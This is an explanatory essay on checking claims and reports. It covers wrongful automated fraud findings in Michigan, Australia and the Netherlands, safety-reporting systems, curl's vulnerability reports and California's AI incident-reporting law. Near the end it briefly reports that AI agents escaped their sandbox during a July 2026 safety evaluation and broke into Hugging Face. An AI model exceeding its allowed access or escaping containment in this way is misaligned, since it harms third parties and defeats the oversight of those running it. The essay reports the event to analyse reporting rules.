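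Bank data could catch other cases. Before paying, a state can check whether the account belongs to the person named on the claim and whether other claims use it. This would stop a thief who claims in someone else's name and has the money sent to his own account, but not one who has opened an account in the victim's name. It also would not stop a person who claims under her own name, in one state, while still working. Finding her requires a record from an employer, which she won't have if she is self-employed.

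According to GAO, the Labor Department had allocated about $1.4 billion by July 2023 to help states prevent fraud and make other improvements. That is just over 1% of GAO's lower estimate of losses to pandemic unemployment insurance fraud. Route Fifty's *Pandemic unemployment insurance fraud could have cost $135B, says government watchdog* (2023) reports that Congress had cut hundreds of millions of dollars from this funding in the June debt-ceiling deal.

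## What happens to honest claimants when a fraud check is wrong?

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan tried to detect unemployment fraud almost entirely by computer, and its MiDAS software made tens of thousands of fraud findings that the state later reversed. Governments in Australia and the Netherlands also wrongly accused large numbers of benefit recipients. In all three cases, the government demanded money back, so a wrong result did more harm than a stopped payment alone would have.

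### Michigan's automated fraud findings

MiDAS searched the records of people on unemployment benefits for discrepancies. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software flagged a claim, generated a questionnaire, and then used logic trees to decide whether the person had committed fraud. It could then garnish wages and intercept tax refunds. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of an appeal ruling, explains that either failing to return the questionnaire or choosing certain answers led to a fraud finding. MiDAS therefore treated people who never saw the questionnaire as if they had admitted fraud. Midpage (2019), which summarises an earlier ruling in the same case, puts the penalty at four times the disputed amount.

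Many of the discrepancies came from bad arithmetic. Employers reported wages by quarter, while people claimed benefits by week, and the agency sometimes spread the quarter's wages evenly over every week. Someone who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining seven weeks of the quarter, would seem to have earned about $460 in each week she claimed.

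By August 2017 the state had reviewed every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

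Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported an earlier figure of 93%, which covered only some of the cases. In most of the reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The agency's main failure was treating a mismatch as proof that people intended to cheat.

Investigators did better than the computer alone, but they may have received different kinds of cases. They also seem to have applied the same faulty rule as the computer. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of 6,872 reversals in staff-handled cases to wage averaging, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed. In another 15%, the agency reversed the finding after it reached the claimant and got new information.

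Few people appealed. The state counted 4,955 cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 that nobody had appealed, yet it reversed about 70% of the unappealed cases. The lack of an appeal was therefore very poor evidence that a finding was right. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives one reason so few appealed. The state auditor found that the agency had not given people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time.

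The agency also had little financial reason to look for its own mistakes. According to Michigan Public, the fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

Michigan agreed to refund more than $20.8 million after the review. A separate $20 million settlement received final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). It covered only people whom the state had forced to pay, or whose tax refunds it had seized, without giving them a chance to defend themselves. Just over 3,000 people qualified, according to a notice from their law firm (Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers, *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*). Michigan Public (2023) reports that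 about 40,000 people were wrongly accused.

The federal lawsuit against agency officials was less successful. In 2019 an appeals court let the claim about inadequate notice and hearings go ahead, but in 2023 it ruled for the supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures broke clearly established law.

### How Robodebt invented debts

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight. According to Information Age, the government divided each person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with those reports. If the figures didn't match, it automatically raised a debt.

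Suppose, with simplified rules, that a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150. A woman is out of work for 13 fortnights, correctly reports no income and receives $7,800. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, stops claiming and earns $26,000 by the end of the year.

| For the 13 fortnights she claimed | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
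| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $175 |
| Total benefit due | $7,800 | $2,275 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,525 |

The tax record and her reports are both accurate, but the government now says she owes $5,525. Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. If a man claims all year, earns $300 every other fortnight and reports none of it, he is overpaid by $975. His income averages only $150 a fortnight, so the calculation shows no debt.

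Averaging income works only for people with steady earnings, which many people on welfare don't have. The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* quotes Justice Murphy of the Federal Court as saying that ministers and senior officials should have realised this.

The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from the government to recipients, who had to show that they didn't owe the money. A lawyer quoted in Law Society Journal points out that the government had to be satisfied that a person was overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual figure cannot establish. Under the scheme, the woman in the example would need to prove that she had earned nothing in months when she had no employer to give her a payslip.

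The Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Level 27 Chambers reports that in 2021 the Federal Court declared that debts based solely on averaging were invalid, with some exceptions. The royal commission's 2023 report found that the method was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act, according to an overview from the financial regulator APRA (2024).

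The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that A$1.76 billion in debts was cancelled or refunded, slightly more than the A$1.7 billion the scheme was meant to recover. A 2021 settlement added A$112 million, and the court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

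### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud over more than a decade, according to DutchNews (2024). The office used risk profiles to choose whom to investigate, and *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (NL Times, 2024) attributes false accusations to an algorithm meant to find cheats. A risk profile can help an agency decide which files to open, but it is not evidence that a particular parent cheated.

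The tax office also treated small errors as fraud and could demand the whole allowance back. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not account for €300 could have to repay all of it, over 30 times the unexplained amount. Appeals evidently did not protect many of the parents, because DutchNews reports that the highest Dutch court later apologised to the victims.

In 2020 the government decided to compensate the parents. It ran a light check and then a fuller review, and guaranteed at least €30,000 to everyone it recognised as a victim. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) counts 69,577 applicants and 43,753 recognised victims by the end of 2025. The light check had missed about 14,740 of those victims, or a third of them. The fuller review gave staff more time and information, and parents more room to tell their story.

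Compensation may also have gone to people who were not victims. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) covers an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say this happened in at least 20,000 cases. At €30,000 each, that would be at least €600 million. The government had recognised these parents as victims because it believed the tax office had stopped their allowance without sending a letter. Records showed that many had received one, but officials assumed the records were incomplete and did not use them. Government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records were accurate.

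The ministry did not explicitly deny the figure but said it could not reach a firm conclusion without reassessing every file, so the 20,000 payments are disputed but have not been proven to be errors. A random audit of a few hundred files at the start could have shown whether the letter records were reliable. Believing every parent was an understandable reaction to the scandal, but the government was again relying on an untested assumption.

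### Losing a valid claim over paperwork

Many honest claimants lose money without anyone accusing them of fraud. In 2014, Flint, Michigan, switched to water from the Flint River without treating it properly, and lead from old pipes got into the supply. Michigan Public's *Some Flint water settlement claimants must fix paperwork problems* reports that a fund of more than $600 million has approved payments for over 25,000 people, many of them children when the water was contaminated.

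Some of those children have since turned 18 and must now sign for themselves. About 990 had not answered signature requests sent over a year earlier, and another 1,571 had not yet answered more recent notices. About 250 people with approved injury claims still had not supplied a valid Social Security number. In 2026 the judge authorised final notices that give people 30 days to fix the problem before the administrator denies and closes their claims. An administrator needs correct details to pay the right person, but a missing signature is almost no evidence of whether a child drank the water.

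Investors complain about similar losses in settlements over misleading statements to shareholders. FRT's *Class Action Administration Challenges, Part 1* says some administrators used to audit only a few claims but now demand records from an independent custodian (the institution that holds an investor's shares) for every claim. An administrator may reject a claim because the broker labeled a trade "BUY" and the custodian labeled it "RECEIVE_VS_PAYMENT". FRT also describes short deadlines, and notices that give codes such as "D-17" without explaining what is wrong.

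FRT files claims for investors and makes money when they need help, and it blames cheaper competitors for some of the errors. It does not say how many genuine claims have been rejected by administrators. The labelling example is still plausible, and an administrator could test it by having people review a random sample of rejected claims.

Even people whom a government has wronged can lose compensation by missing a deadline. Michigan required two forms with deadlines nine days apart, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency False Fraud Class Action Deadline Nears* (2023). Robodebt victims had to register by 6 March 2026, or by 15 May if they applied late. Services Australia already knew who many of the eligible people were, because it had sent them notices. It could have let them skip registration, at least where it also held current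 bank details. A cheaper safeguard is to set aside money for people who miss the deadline. Legal Reader reports that a later Michigan settlement, worth about $55 million, reserved $1.1 million for them.

### Setting a threshold from the cost of each error

An administrator can decide how much evidence it needs by comparing the harm from each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, *C*₁ the cost of rejecting a genuine claim and *C*₂ the cost of paying a false one. Rejecting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*₁, and paying it has an expected cost of *pC*₂. Rejection is therefore better only when

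*p* > *C*₁/(*C*₁ + *C*₂)

If wrongly rejecting an honest claim does as much harm as paying a false one, rejection is justified only when a claim is more than 50% likely to be false. If wrongly rejecting an honest claim does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%.

Michigan's fraud findings fell short of that. If $1,000 is in dispute and the penalty is fourfold, a wrong finding costs an honest person at least $4,000, while a missed fraud costs the state $1,000, leaving aside deterrence. A fraud finding would then need to be at least 80% likely to be right, but the state's review upheld only 15% of the computer's findings and 56% of those that investigators had handled. At 15%, a fraud finding would be justified only if each missed fraud cost the state more than $22,000.

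Demanding repayment without a penalty would need much weaker evidence of intent, because it does less harm to someone who made an honest mistake. Michigan could have asked people to return overpayments and made fraud findings only when it had evidence of deliberate deception.

An administrator can also investigate a claim before deciding. If an investigation costs *k* and always finds the truth, it is worth doing when *k* is less than both *pC*₂ and (1 − *p*)*C*₁. With the costs above and a $100 investigation, the administrator should pay claims with less than a 10% chance of being false, reject those above 97.5% and investigate the rest. The delay from investigating adds to the cost, as delay did for the Los Angeles survivors who had borrowed against their payouts.

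### When strict checks help honest claimants

In a fixed fund, every false claim that the administrator pays takes money from genuine claimants. Suppose that 10,000 genuine and 90,000 false claims share $1 million, and a strict check stops 95% of the false claims but also rejects 20% of the genuine ones:

| | No check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine claims paid | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| False claims paid | 90,000 | 4,500 |
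| Payment per claim | $10 | $80 |
| Total paid to genuine claimants | $100,000 | $640,000 |

The strict check leaves 2,000 honest people with nothing, but honest claimants as a group receive over six times as much. Before anyone knows whom the check will reject, each honest claimant would do better to accept it. This is a strong argument for strict checks in consumer settlements, where false claims are common and an honest person who is wrongly rejected loses only a small payment.

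The argument is weaker when false claims are rare or payments are large. With only 200 false claims among the 10,200, the same check would still reject 2,000 genuine claimants but raise the total paid to genuine claimants by only about 2%. In Flint, payments go up to $25,000. If the fund took that sum from one claimant and divided it among 25,000 others, each would gain a dollar, which hardly makes up for that claimant's loss.

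Government benefits usually have no fixed fund, so rejecting an honest person doesn't raise anyone else's payment. Weak checks can still be very expensive. Michigan had earlier penalised people on weak evidence. During the pandemic, it removed fraud controls from MiDAS to pay people faster, according to Bridge Michigan. WKAR's *Auditor General’s report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021) reports an estimated $3.9 billion in overpayments on pandemic claims.

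### Reviews that can overturn a result

A human reviewer doesn't help much if he has to apply the rule that caused the mistake. A Michigan investigator who accepted averaged wages would confirm the computer's finding no matter how carefully he read the file. He needed weekly wage records and the authority to reject any finding that lacked them. When the agency later reviewed these cases, it reversed the findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown.

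Claimants also need to know what they have to answer. If a notice says "your employer reported wages for the week of 4 May", an honest person can respond with a dismissal letter, but an unexplained fraud code doesn't show them what evidence to send. If someone doesn't reply, the administrator should try another way of reaching them, and should not collect a penalty until they have had a real chance to respond.

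Even with good notices, the administrator can't rely on appeals alone to measure its errors, because people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't. It should also have independent reviewers examine a random sample of rejected claims, including those that nobody appealed. Michigan could have discovered its problem with a few hundred such reviews in 2013. If the true reversal rate was 85%, a sample of 200 would have given an estimate within about five percentage points of it.

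## How do safety-reporting systems in other industries treat unverified reports?

A safety agency that accepts a false report usually loses only an analyst's time, whereas a benefits agency that accepts a false claim may lose money it can't recover. But ignoring a true safety report could leave a dangerous fault in an aircraft. If ignoring a real hazard does 1,000 times as much harm as following up a false report, the threshold rule for rejecting claims implies that a safety agency should discard a report only when it is more than 99.9% likely to be false.

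A system built to find new hazards can accept almost every report and check later whether the reports form a pattern, but one that assigns fault or awards money has to verify reports first because its decisions affect a particular person or company. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared incident reporting in nine American industries to learn how it should cover AI systems. They found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to need opposite designs. For example, a pilot is less likely to admit a mistake to an agency that may fine him for it.

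Four American and international systems show the range:

| Reports about | Who reports | Main check | Often left unverified | What the data can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine side effects | Anyone | Staff seek medical records in serious cases | Whether the vaccine caused the illness | Choosing possible side effects to study |
| Aviation hazards | Mostly flight crews | Experts read each report and may phone the reporter | Whether the account is accurate | Learning how mistakes happen |
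| Automated-vehicle crashes | Manufacturers and operators | The regulator can demand more information | Crashes the company never heard about | Choosing crashes and defects to investigate |
| Software vulnerabilities | Anyone | Maintainers make the fault happen again | How likely the fault is to harm real users | Fixing the fault |

### Vaccine side effects

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System accepts reports from anyone, and doctors and manufacturers must report certain events. Staff ask for medical records in serious cases, such as deaths or hospital stays. These records can confirm that the patient received the vaccine and then fell ill, but they usually can't show that the vaccine caused the illness.

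Coincidence alone will produce many accurate reports. Suppose an illness strikes one person in 1,000 each year, and 100 million people get a vaccine that has no effect on it. About 1,900 of them will still fall ill within a week of the injection.

Vaccine-safety analysts look for illnesses that make up an unusually large share of one vaccine's reports. If 2% of the reports about one vaccine mention fainting, compared with 0.5% for other vaccines, the fourfold difference is a reason to investigate. Analysts can calculate it without knowing how many people received each vaccine, but news coverage of fainting could produce the same difference. The next step is a controlled study that doesn't rely on volunteered reports. In 1999, reports of a bowel obstruction in babies led American officials to suspend the use of a new rotavirus vaccine, and later studies confirmed the link.

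### Aviation reports without names

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of an airline crash. NASA's *CALLBACK* explains that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted crews to share safety problems more quickly. The FAA asked NASA to run the system because NASA does not police pilots. ASRS opened in April 1976 and has received over two million reports, according to Wei and Heim.

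Pilots have a reason to report their own mistakes, because the FAA waives certain penalties for people who report an incident within 10 days (*ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*). The violation must be accidental, and according to NASA, the FAA must not have found that the person committed another in the previous five years. The waiver removes only the penalty, so the FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, according to *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program*, a summary by the law firm Shackelford. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, the agency can't use the reports as evidence in disciplinary cases, except those involving crimes or accidents.

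At NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), two experts read every report within three to five days (NASA, 2021). Staff then combine different people's accounts of the same event into one record before removing the names. vigiMatch lacks this advantage because it looks for duplicates in drug reports that are already anonymised. An analyst may also phone the reporter to clarify something, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA then deletes all identifying details and returns the part of the form that carried them, which the reporter keeps as proof of filing. After that, nobody can contact the reporter with new questions.

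NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify or validate the reports. The FAA warns that poor visibility, inexperience or the shock of an event can make an account inaccurate. Deliberate lies are probably a smaller problem, because a pilot who wants the waiver needs proof that he filed a report and gains little by embellishing it.

The waiver affects which events people report. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude has a stronger reason to file than one who noticed a badly lit runway. The reports are therefore much better for learning how a mistake happens than for estimating how often it happens.

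### Crashes of automated vehicles

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The agency knows who filed each report, so it can ask questions, demand records and penalise a company that leaves crashes out. These reports are much easier to check than NASA's, but some crashes may still be missing.

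A car's manufacturer and the company that operates it may both report the same crash, so there can be more reports than crashes. Companies also learn of crashes in different ways. Some cars automatically send data to the manufacturer after a collision, while other manufacturers may hear nothing until a driver complains or the police call. Suppose two companies' fleets each have 100 crashes over the same distance. If one company learns of 95 and the other learns of 30, the first will look about three times as dangerous, even if both report everything they know.

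Companies can mislead a regulator even when the law requires them to answer its questions. Wei and Heim describe car makers that gave NHTSA misleading responses during defect investigations and denied that the problems affected safety. One of these car makers later recalled vehicles for the same problems NHTSA had identified.

### Testing a software flaw by reproducing it

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The flaw stays in the program until someone fixes it, so the program's maintainers can test a report by triggering the flaw themselves. A good report includes a reproducer, a script or small program that triggers the flaw. The maintainers run it on the current version. If the flaw appears, they write a fix and run the reproducer again to confirm that the fix works. They can also run it on older versions to find out when the flaw first appeared.

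Checking a bug report with a reproducer, the code or steps that trigger the flaw, does not require trust in the reporter. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, he says that most people who report flaws to curl are strangers, that many use pseudonyms, and that their age, employer and experience don't matter. Once NASA has removed a pilot's name from a report, it can no longer ask the pilot about it, but a reproducer works just as well when nobody knows who wrote it.

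Reproducing a reported flaw can also be quick. In September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a curl user's computer. The report came with a complete test setup, and curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours.

A failed attempt to reproduce a fault is weaker evidence. That attack needed an upload of roughly the right size and a particular pattern of memory use, which varies between versions of Linux. Someone who tested it on a different computer might have seen only a crash, or nothing.

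A report that can be reproduced may still not describe a vulnerability. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers judged five (11%) to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the weakness it warned about. So 41 reports identified something wrong with the program, but only five met curl's definition of a vulnerability, which the project had recently tightened.

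A reproducer shows what a program does, but someone still has to decide whether that behaviour is intended and whether an attacker could benefit from it. Earlier in 2026, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model labelled five findings in curl as "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team accepted one. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug.

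### Machine-written false reports to curl

In April 2019 curl began paying for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes. Rewards eventually ranged from about $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* gives the results for the first 477 reports, which arrived over about five and a half years. The maintainers confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities and another 92 as ordinary bugs. They rejected 311, which was usually little burden because they could dismiss the worst reports within minutes.

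Language models made false reports longer and more convincing. By July 2025, about 20% of that year's submissions were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. At a 5% success rate, finding one vulnerability would take 20 reports and 30 to 240 person-hours, compared with 10 to 80 person-hours at the earlier rate of 15%.

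curl tried several deterrents. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reports that Stenberg added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. When he banned people, they could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped a little. HackerOne also lowered the reputation scores of people who sent bad reports, but newcomers had no reputation to lose. As with anonymous settlement claims, a false report cost almost nothing to file and carried almost no penalty.

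Some people suggested that curl charge a fee for each report and refund it if the report was valid. Stenberg thought that international payments would be too much trouble and that a fee would deter some people with genuine findings.

curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. By then it had paid more than $100,000 and confirmed 87 vulnerabilities through the programme. Stenberg suspected that the money was a large part of the problem. But HackerOne's figures showed no similar rise in reports to other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, so money can't be the whole explanation.

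### What happened after the rewards ended

Reports became less frequent at first. In Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, he thought it was too early to draw a conclusion and noted that some slop was still arriving. curl had also moved its reporting form from HackerOne to GitHub when it stopped paying. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and the reports soon improved. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, says that slop was no longer a problem:

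| Period | Did curl pay rewards? | Share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | Under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | No | 15–16% |

Nobody can tell how much ending the rewards contributed to the improvement in the table. It may have driven away some careless reporters, but curl also switched platforms twice and AI tools improved within the same few months. When someone asked on social media what the project had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". By then, curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and almost all of them involved AI. Rejecting reports because a machine wrote them would have been a bad long-term policy, since by spring 2026 it would have meant rejecting nearly all the genuine ones.

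The better reports created even more work. Curl received twice as many reports and confirmed at least three times as large a share of them, so it had at least six times as many genuine vulnerabilities to deal with. By May it was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg says in *The pressure* that he spent almost all his time on them. Some were detailed duplicates, apparently because people were searching the same code with similar tools.

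curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg accepts that risk for minor flaws, but curl still handles serious ones in private.

### Anonymity, completeness and verification

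Wei and Heim studied nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. When the law requires companies to report, the receiving agency usually knows who they are and can ask for more evidence. These requirements mostly cover serious harm, such as deaths and major injuries. They can produce a large share of the information a regulator receives. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database are ones that manufacturers are required to file.

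However, mandatory reports miss most incidents because most cause no serious harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A hospital can learn from a nurse who noticed the wrong drug in time, but she may keep quiet if her report could end up in court. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. Confidentiality can therefore make a collection of reports more complete, but also make each report harder to check.

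Protecting reporters does not always persuade companies to take part. The Federal Railroad Administration modeled its reporting system on the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and also asked NASA to run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined. Some later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute ASRS's success partly to the FAA's decision to involve the aviation industry early in the design.

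Companies can also avoid mandatory reporting by exploiting the rules. Some US states did not require companies to disclose a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted. Companies used this exemption even when thieves had also taken the key that unlocked the data. States that closed the loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, possibly because companies took more care. A regulator that examined only the reports it received would not have found these undisclosed breaches.

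Wei and Heim compare how these systems are organised but don't measure the accuracy of their reports, so their study can't show how many false reports anonymity lets through. An operator could estimate this without exposing every reporter by checking a random sample of reports before removing the names. NASA could already do this, because its analysts can phone reporters while their contact details are still on file. The calls would need to stay confidential, since pilots might stop reporting if they thought they were talking to an investigator.

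### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The number of reports depends on how much people use something, how often it goes wrong and how often someone reports the problem:

reports = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents reported

Here are two imaginary products:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 1 million |
| Incidents per million uses | 10 | 40 |
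| Total incidents | 100 | 40 |
| Share reported | 50% | 10% |
| Reports | 50 | 4 |

Product B is four times as dangerous per use as product A, but A has more than 12 times as many reports. Dividing reports by uses gives five per million for A and four per million for B, so A still looks slightly worse.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that raw counts of AI incidents can make a more harmful system look the same as a more widely used one. It recommends estimating exposure and harm separately. This corrects for differences in use, but an analyst also needs to know whether people are equally willing to report problems with each system.

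Willingness to report can change quickly. If a hospital promises not to punish nurses who report mistakes, the number of reported mistakes may rise even as patients become safer. New reports to curl fell almost to zero in July 2026 because the project had closed its reporting form, not because the program had no flaws.

Even a count of fully verified reports is not a rate, because it also depends on how hard people search. Curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, more than the 73 it confirmed from reports in the first five and a half years of its reward programme. This is weak evidence that the code had become less safe, because far more people were searching it with much better tools.

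An operator can estimate the share of incidents that go unreported by finding some incidents independently and checking whether they were reported, as the US health inspectors did with hospital harm events. A vehicle regulator could draw a random sample of each company's crashes from police or insurance records and look for them in the company's reports. If it found 95% of one company's crashes and 30% of another's, it could adjust their totals before comparing them.

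## Which of these checks work for reports of AI incidents?

Journalists and members of the public produce many reports of AI incidents, some of which are duplicates, hoaxes or accounts of incidents that AI didn't cause. Methods from drug safety and consumer settlements can help with those. AI developers file few reports, and officials know who sent each one. The main risk with developers' reports is that one leaves an incident out, files late or makes the incident sound minor, and a search for duplicates or invented people can't reveal that.

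### Public databases and news monitors

McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began building the AI Incident Database in 2018 because companies kept repeating mistakes that nobody had recorded. Anyone can submit a report. Editors group all the reports about one event under a single incident number, so a crash that 20 newspapers cover counts once. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new incident numbers for May to July 2026.

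That total depends heavily on what the editors chose to research. When fake videos appeared around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases, and at least 15 of the 148 titles concern Kosovo. Other new incident numbers belong to old events, including one from January 2020. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that sorts news articles automatically. One entry, OECD's *California Penalizes Autonomous Vehicles After AI-Driven Traffic Violations and Injuries*, began with an article about new fines for robotaxi companies. The software classified it as an incident because the article mentioned illegal manoeuvres, blocked ambulances and an injured child. These separate events share one entry. By contrast, the AI Incident Database's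 summer batch has six incident numbers for Waymo robotaxis alone, so adding the two collections' counts would give a meaningless total.

The OECD labels the summaries and the reasons for classification in its AI incident monitor as AI-generated, and says the monitor's contents are not its official views. Software that reads only an article can judge whether the article describes harm from an AI system, but not whether it is accurate. The monitor is therefore a good way to find cases for a person to check.

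### Repeats, hoaxes and wrong causes

Neither collection pays people for reports, so there is little reason to file thousands under invented names. Duplicates are a more ordinary problem. Record linkage can find many of them, but it could also merge separate events. In March 2026 a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, and two days later a Coco delivery robot reportedly did the same. A program that compared the meaning of the two stories would probably score them as near-identical. The AI Incident Database correctly lists them separately, as incidents 1567 and 1568. The exact date, the place and the company's name are probably better for matching than the wording of the story.

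Shared wording can also show that one news site copied another. Ten articles that cite the same police statement are only one piece of evidence.

Hoaxes need more care because a false story can contain a real AI incident. Incident 1479 concerns false reports of burglary and sexual battery in St. Petersburg, Florida, that used a ChatGPT-generated image of a homeless man who didn't exist. An editor who rejected the whole report because the crimes never happened would lose a real case of someone misusing an AI-generated image.

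Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real is a poor check. According to two other titles in the batch, Grok labelled an authentic video of the Israeli prime minister a deepfake, and Gemini and Grok misidentified an authentic photograph of a graveyard.

The cause is usually the hardest part to confirm. After a fatal crash at a Texas home, a Tesla driver reportedly said that the car's driver-assistance mode was on. The driver had a reason to blame the car, as Tesla would to blame the driver. Data from the car might settle the question, but a news report of the driver's statement can't. The incident's title records only that statement, and many other titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly". Wording titles this way is honest and takes little effort, but anyone who only counts entries will treat the allegations as facts.

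### California's reporting portal

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a single online portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. Large developers also send the office a summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally.

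According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, a critical safety incident report needs only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers don't have to include logs or name the victim. The office must review their reports, but this section of the law doesn't describe any steps for checking them.

The office may also review reports from the public, but it doesn't have to. That seems to be the wrong priority for detecting omissions, because a victim's report could be the only sign that a developer left something out. A victim who doesn't know which company's model was involved may also struggle to explain why an incident qualifies.

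Secrecy also prevents those affected by an incident from checking the report. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, although legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with parts removed. From January 2027 the office must also produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information. A company that had suffered a breach couldn't tell from combined figures whether the developer had reported it or described it fairly.

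The law also has a very high threshold for reporting. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that a catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion of theft or damage. Smaller incidents count only in particular cases, such as when a developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running in July 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A state official later said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law therefore doesn't require developers to report such an attack.

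The official, Jonathan Snow, was speaking at a legislative hearing on 10 August. According to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a legislator asked him whether the portal had received any reports. Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't give a number. He also said the recent incidents had become known through voluntary disclosure.

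In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The state published its answer on 18 November, but Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, describes it as a set of recommendations for legislation, so the old threshold still applied to developers in December 2026.

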